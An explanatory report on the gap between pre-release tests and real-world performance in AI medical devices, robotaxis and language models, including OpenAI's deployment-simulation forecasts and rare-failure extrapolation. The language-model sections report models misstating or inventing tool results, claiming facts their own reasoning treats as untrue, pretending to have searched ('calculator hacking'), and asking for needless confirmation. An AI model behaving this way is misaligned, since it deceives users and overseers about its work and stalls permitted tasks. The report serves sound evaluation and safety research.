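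Flaws in AI are usually harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and confirm that the old attack no longer works, but fixing a jailbreak usually only makes it less likely to succeed, and variations may still work. If the developer has released the model's files for anyone to download, it cannot fix the copies people already have.

Software companies also rate the severity of flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Ratings depend on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been rated severe in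 December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would be rated 0 today because every scanner detects it. Raters may well disagree about how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, as Anthropic and the US government apparently did over Fable 5.

A bounty also works only if researchers can report what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, whereas cybersecurity built a disclosure system decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff find and report such flaws. When the government ordered the restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

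## Medical devices and automated vehicles: performance in tests and in use

Records of tests before release and failures afterwards go back further for medicine and driving than for chatbots. Hospitals record what happened to each patient, and American regulators publish recalls, so outsiders can sometimes compare a product's test results with its performance in use.

### What the FDA asks for before sale

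The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI medical devices by three main routes. Most take the 510(k) route, which requires a new product to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) explain in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that this route does not require a company to test its device on new patients before sale. A company whose software spots bleeding on brain scans can usually compare it with an older product using stored scans. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device, whose makers must show safety and effectiveness without relying on similarity to an earlier product. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes.

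Judging a new device by its equivalence to an earlier one can let performance decline from product to product. If each of five successive products is one percentage point less sensitive than the last, and each company's test is too small to detect the difference, the fifth is five points less sensitive than the original.

The FDA sometimes agrees a pass mark with a company in advance. For IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, the pass mark was 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported that it reached 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity in a trial at ten American primary care sites, and that it could analyse the photographs of 96% of patients.

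Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 authorised AI medical devices by December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. The other devices may still have been tested, since a company can measure accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial. However, a radiologist who buys one usually knows how often it agrees with experts but not whether it helps patients.

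### Approving updates in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to its device. That rule suits a hip implant better than software, which its maker could improve every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

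The maker of an eye-screening system might plan to support a second type of camera. Its protocol could require photographs of 500 patients taken with that camera and a sensitivity of at least 85%. The plan lets the maker release the updated system without another submission only if it passes. The maker sets the test before anyone knows the result, but the plan can cover only changes that it foresaw.

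In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises doctors and relaxed its approach to some tools that offer a single recommendation. In February, new quality management rules based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect. These changes affected the rules around testing more than the tests themselves, and neither set a general accuracy threshold for AI.

### Epic's sepsis model

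Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, needs quick treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without FDA clearance, so its record is evidence about a developer's own tests, not the FDA's.

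Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, and only about one in eight patients flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

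Most of the gap came from how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined a successful prediction. Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a prediction could count as correct even if it reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician intervened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of them, Karandeep Singh, as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

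In outside evaluations, the model's scores ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A reliable warning would be especially valuable in those hospitals.

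In 2022, Epic released a revised model that addressed the earlier criticisms of method and that each hospital could adjust using its own past records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had begun using the revised model. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of the cases it could assess.

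| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of assessable cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

This time the developer's forecast was largely accurate, at least for AUC. The new model also outperformed the original at every site, where the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital could not have determined its alert threshold from Epic's figures. Michigan would have missed more cases at Emory's threshold of 37 than it did at 14.

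The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis before the scores became reliable. Including those patients, as the bottom row does, lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

The 2026 figures may also slightly overstate the model's performance. Staff could see its alerts, and an alert may have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

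### How results change at new hospitals

Medical AI models commonly do worse on outside data, and Epic's first model was an extreme case. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on data from outside the original test set, 24% of them by more than 10%. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), AUC typically fell by about 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. Only a third of the studies in that review had tested their models on such data.

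*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) describes a model whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% when researchers moved it to a group of older trauma patients. Among 100 patients without the condition, false alarms would rise from 6 to 30. The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it finds, stayed about the same (85% and then 86%), so a hospital that checked only sensitivity would have missed the problem.

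Averages across studies can make the problem look minor. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), average sensitivity was 92% in studies that used only internal tests and 90% in those that used outside data. But the 95% prediction interval for the studies using outside data, the range in which a new study's true sensitivity would probably fall, ran from 32% to 99%. The average is therefore little help to a hospital trying to predict how well such a tool will detect lupus in its own patients.

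Refitting a model to local data can sometimes improve its performance. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had an AUC of only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it to local records raised the AUC to 0.75. This result supports testing at each hospital, although small hospitals may have too few cases to test a model, let alone refit it.

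### Recalls and missing clinical studies

If weak testing lets faults through, devices with less evidence should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, and 109 of those events were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

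Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Company type had a stronger link with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

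A 2026 follow-up makes the case for clinical studies look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The raw recall rates were 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the devices also differed in other ways. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of stand-alone programs, and a study of diagnostic accuracy will not detect a hardware fault such as a bad cable. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, Ren and colleagues' model estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates had intervals from under 2% to over 12%.

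The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain. Neither can prove that testing prevented a recall, because careful companies may both run more studies and build better devices. Recalls also undercount failures, since a model that misses 5% more tumours at one hospital may go unnoticed and never be recalled.

Ren and colleagues found a clue that accuracy tests may overlook problems in how people use devices. Of the 31 devices with reports of such problems, 12 had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872. The first group is small, but a test on stored scans has no user, so it cannot reveal that a nurse will hold the probe at the wrong angle or that a doctor will run the program on the wrong kind of patient.

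### Eye screening in Thailand

In Thailand, about 200 retinal specialists serve some 4.5 million people with diabetes, who need regular checks for an eye disease called diabetic retinopathy. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had built a system that detected the disease with over 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

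Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics and interviewed them. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose pictures the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed uploads. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

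None of this would lower an accuracy score that counts only the photographs the system accepts. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, its developer can truthfully report 95% accuracy. Yet only 76% of all photographs get a correct immediate answer, and one patient in five leaves without a result. IDx-DR's trial had at least published the share of patients the system could assess, but a figure from American sites would not have predicted how many photographs the system would reject under the lighting in Chiang Mai.

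Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says the researchers responded to what they saw by changing the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone asked the patient to travel.

Deep learning screening for diabetic retinopathy was as accurate in clinics as earlier tests had predicted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from the more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. The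 system detected 97.0% of severe cases and graded the rest as moderate disease.

Buyers should not assume that result applies to rival products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* compared several systems in Indian public health settings. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98%, and specificity from 14% to 96%. The system that did best overall detected only 68% of cases, well below the benchmark the FDA set for IDx-DR.

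### Why road miles alone cannot prove a car safe

An eye-screening company can find hundreds of diseased eyes to test on, but a car company that wants to show that its software rarely kills anyone has to measure a much rarer event. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 90 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out how this affects road testing.

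They began with the best case, in which the test cars kill nobody. By the rule of three, the number of miles needed to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human one is:

miles = 3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required miles. If one person died during that time, the fleet would have to drive even more.

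Estimating the death rate takes far longer. The margin of error on a count of *N* independent events is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*N*, as a share of the count, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. A test with an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, if they really are, takes about 11 billion miles.

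The company would also have to keep its software unchanged for those centuries, because miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The public would bear the risk throughout that time.

The argument applies to deaths but is weaker for more common events. Human drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so establishing the same 20% margin takes 125 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed that total in 2025, but mostly with paying passengers on board, so the evidence came after release.

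### Simulation, scenarios and safety cases

Developers try to get around the problem by simulating only near-misses and crashes, since most driving is uneventful. A simulation can cover more dangerous situations in a day than a test fleet encounters in years. Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, with another 10% made less severe.

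The simulation is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat common human mistakes, such as speeding or running a red light, but much weaker evidence about mistakes no human would make, since the crash files contain none. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones.

Scenario tests of automated vehicles take place on a track or in a computer simulation. Testers define a situation, such as another car cutting in, then vary the speeds and distances. They can test a situation thoroughly, but only if they think to include it.

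A safety case is a written argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. A company might claim that its taxi can handle pedestrians in central Phoenix, split the claim into parts such as detecting people at night, and attach test results to each part. Reviewers can then challenge any step. This makes gaps easier to see, but the company still writes the argument, and if it overlooks a hazard, the safety case will include no evidence about it.

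### The UN rules

Many countries, including EU members and Japan, approve vehicle models under United Nations regulations before the models go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which tests how well software drives, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane while the driver does something else. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres an hour. From January 2023, an amendment raised the limit to 130 and permitted lane changes.

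The regulation has something that the EU AI Act lacks, a numerical performance requirement. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time left before a collision is greater than:

relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the minimum time to collision at which a car braking at 6 metres per second squared can match the other car's speed without touching it. The second term, 0.35 seconds, allows time to react. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres. Below that limit, the regulation allows for the possibility that a crash is unavoidable. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

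No such formula could cover a robotaxi, which has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and police officers waving it through a red light. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general and sent them to a vote scheduled for June. The draft rules rely on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, track and road tests, and reports on performance in use.

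### What went wrong on the road

Robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver before the company's worst failure. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over to avoid blocking traffic, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

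Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not when a person is under the car, and Cruise's software could not reliably recognise that case. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, 5 million miles of driving would have had a 5% to 39% chance of including one. Fleet driving alone would therefore probably not have revealed the fault before launch, and Cruise discovered it only afterwards, although a tester could have staged such a collision with a dummy in an afternoon.

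Cruise initially failed to make clear to regulators that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended its driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The recalls below all involved software that the companies could update without replacing parts. Each recall figure is the number of vehicles running the faulty version, which is a poor measure of how serious the fault was.

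| Company and date of failure | What happened | How it came to light | Vehicles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, March 2023 | Car misjudged a bending bus and hit its rear | Crash | 300 |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian | Crash and video | 950 |
| Waymo, December 2023 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was under tow at an odd angle | Crashes | 444 |
| Waymo, May 2024 | Car hit a utility pole in an alley | Crash | 672 |
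| Waymo, 2022–2024 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Crash reports and a federal investigation | 1,212 |
| Waymo, 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Video of one incident, then footage from school bus cameras | About 3,000 |

In the first and third rows, the software detected the object but predicted its motion wrongly. Cruise's software predicted how the back of a long, jointed bus would move based on the front, which it could no longer see. Waymo's predicted that a truck would travel in the direction it faced, although a tow truck was pulling it at an angle. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation by 2020, but this had not prepared its cars for that truck. Every car in a fleet shares the same flaw, so a second Waymo car hit the truck minutes after the first. A different human driver would have been unlikely to repeat the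 mistake.

The school bus violations are harder to excuse as a surprise, because every American learner driver has to know that traffic stops for a bus with its red lights flashing. Any list of test scenarios should include that situation. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 violations in the autumn of 2025 and said that some came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. It was exposed by a video of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, which prompted a federal investigation. The Austin district then added footage from cameras already on its buses to catch human drivers.

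### Crash rates beside the failures

An automated car can have failures that its tests missed and still be safer than a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

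The researchers work for Waymo, and they had to make assumptions about human crash rates, such as how many minor crashes people never report. Those assumptions could change the estimated advantage in minor crashes, but police seldom miss a serious injury, and an 85% reduction is too large for such adjustments to explain. A 2024 study of insurance data by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also found an advantage, with two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

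The paper covers too few miles to show whether automated vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so a record with none would be little evidence of greater safety. Kalra and Paddock's argument still holds for fatal crashes nine years later.

A low average crash rate does not rule out a severe failure. In September 2023, Cruise published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over the cars' first million driverless miles. A few weeks later, one of the cars dragged a pedestrian after a crash. The comparison estimated how often the cars crashed, and it could not show what they would do after an unusual crash.

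### Failures that a different test would have found

Tests could have revealed several of these important failures before the products were in use, but nobody ran them in time. Michigan's researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first model using stored records, and any large hospital with similar records could have done the same before it switched the alerts on. A week of testing in a Thai clinic would have shown that the photographs were too dark. Developers can stage a person under a car, or a stopped school bus, without operating a fleet.

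Tests were good at measuring performance on the cases and by the definition that the testers had chosen. Google's accuracy figures still held in Thai and Indian clinics, and Epic's second forecast was about right. Epic's first forecast was wrong largely because the company had measured something other than early warning.

Some things can only be learned after release. Testers cannot list every unusual object a tow truck might carry, and no company can drive enough miles before launch to measure how often its cars will cause deaths. People also change their behaviour once a system is in use, as doctors may when they see an alert.

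Hospitals can narrow the gap between tests and use by running a model silently, so that it scores real patients but staff do not see the alerts. Car companies do something similar when they put a safety driver behind the wheel. Both methods expose the software to real conditions before anyone depends on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the hospitals were already relying on the alerts to care for patients.

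## Forecasting a language model's behaviour before release

The developer of a chatbot can test an unreleased model on old conversations, much as a hospital can run a sepsis model silently. The developer takes a real exchange between a user and the current model, deletes the model's last answer and has the new model write another, which the user never sees. The seller of the résumé ranker could likewise run last month's applications through a new language model before switching to it.

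OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how well the method had forecast the behaviour of OpenAI's own models.

### Replaying real conversations

The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to each message and delete the rest.
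2. The candidate model answers each message.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, counts the answers that show each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying details. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and conversations through software that connects directly to the models, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

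The team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involve harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment or reinforcing someone's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the forecasts pre-registered, which is true in the sense that the team had not yet seen the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

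### Good at large changes, no better overall than assuming no change

The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of harmful content. Predicting whether the rate of each kind would rise or fall over three successive model changes gave 27 predictions to check.

In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts, so they predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, little better than chance. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4,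 the model with blind forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly and the hard prompts two.

The simulation also estimated how often each behaviour would occur. OpenAI reports that the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers would be about 7 or 15. But developers can make a forecast with much less effort by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table compares both forecasts with the observed rates for some of GPT-5.4's behaviours, in cases per 100,000 answers.

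| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

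Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did not predict better than assuming no change. It came closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would give the simulation a result at least this favourable about 66% of the time.

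This result is inconclusive because a few common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation would have come out ahead without the fifth row of the table, and fallen much further behind without the first. The team had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate in the fifth row, registering it as 74 instead of 268, which made the simulation look better. Correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

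The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change. The forecasts can also give false reassurance. For harassment, calculator hacking and the false facts in the fifth row, the simulation forecast a fall of at least a third from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate rose.

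The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the hard prompts is also tentative. The simulation's estimates were closer for six of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. But Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers knew of no other significant new form of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. Their automated audit found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the method could have revealed it before users encountered it.

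The audit found one common behaviour in hindsight, which is limited evidence that it would find others. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour, and the team concluded that none occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

Predicting how often GPT-5.4 would show this failure was much harder. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation could therefore detect a failure and still give a badly wrong estimate of its frequency. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current system.

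### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again in the simulation. The model and the users' requests were the same as in the real product, so any large difference in the results pointed to the simulation. To measure the effect of changes in what users asked, the team compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers in two sets of conversations, GPT-5.2's and its own.

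Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated answers with different software from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much more accurate.

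Rates also varied over time, and in the median category they varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those months, so users may not have caused all of the variation. Using only the most recent conversations might help, but even a perfect simulation of past use will miss anything new that users start doing later.

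### Who measured what

OpenAI employees studied OpenAI's models with an OpenAI grader, on private conversations that outsiders cannot inspect, and the company has an interest in showing that its tests work. But the team registered its forecasts publicly and published the comparison it did not win. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must show that test results hold outside the test, and a comparison like this is much stronger evidence of that than a description of the test environment.

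Using the same grader before and after release can hide errors in the forecast. If the grader always misses a certain kind of harm, it will count no cases in either the simulation or real use, and the forecast will look perfect. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect many forms of dishonesty, so it may miss them in a model that reasons less openly.

### Public conversations and agents

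Outside researchers can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 of them. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but weak grounds for choosing a product.

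*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. The old conversations are a poor guide to agents' work, since about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outside auditor would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

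Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and they ranked in nearly the same order in both. But GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models, and the rankings may agree only because both measure general quality.

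Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may edit files or send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The OpenAI team therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

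They tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated sessions to identify the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI has since made such forecasts part of its release documents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting the model's misbehaviour in coding work for OpenAI employees. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers give agents different work than OpenAI's staff do, so they may not see the same improvement.

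### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion answers daily. Replaying old conversations can also miss failures that depend on a new tool, because earlier users did not have it.

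Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare failures from tests in which the model may never fail. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested its Claude models. Their method starts from the chance that a question gets a harmful answer on any one attempt. They call this the question's elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it into a score:

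ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with the danger. The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of questions that score at least ψ, and *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the line. Extending the line to a larger *n* forecasts the score of the most dangerous question among that many. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions take one of three shapes. The straight line matches one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

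For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the exponent by 1.5.

| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
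| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer that saw no harmful answers in testing would learn that one question in a set of 100,000 would probably get a harmful answer after about 60 attempts. Many low-risk questions can also add up to a high total risk.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, some with only 100 questions, 72% were that close. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true risk were 1 in 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve for the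 scores.

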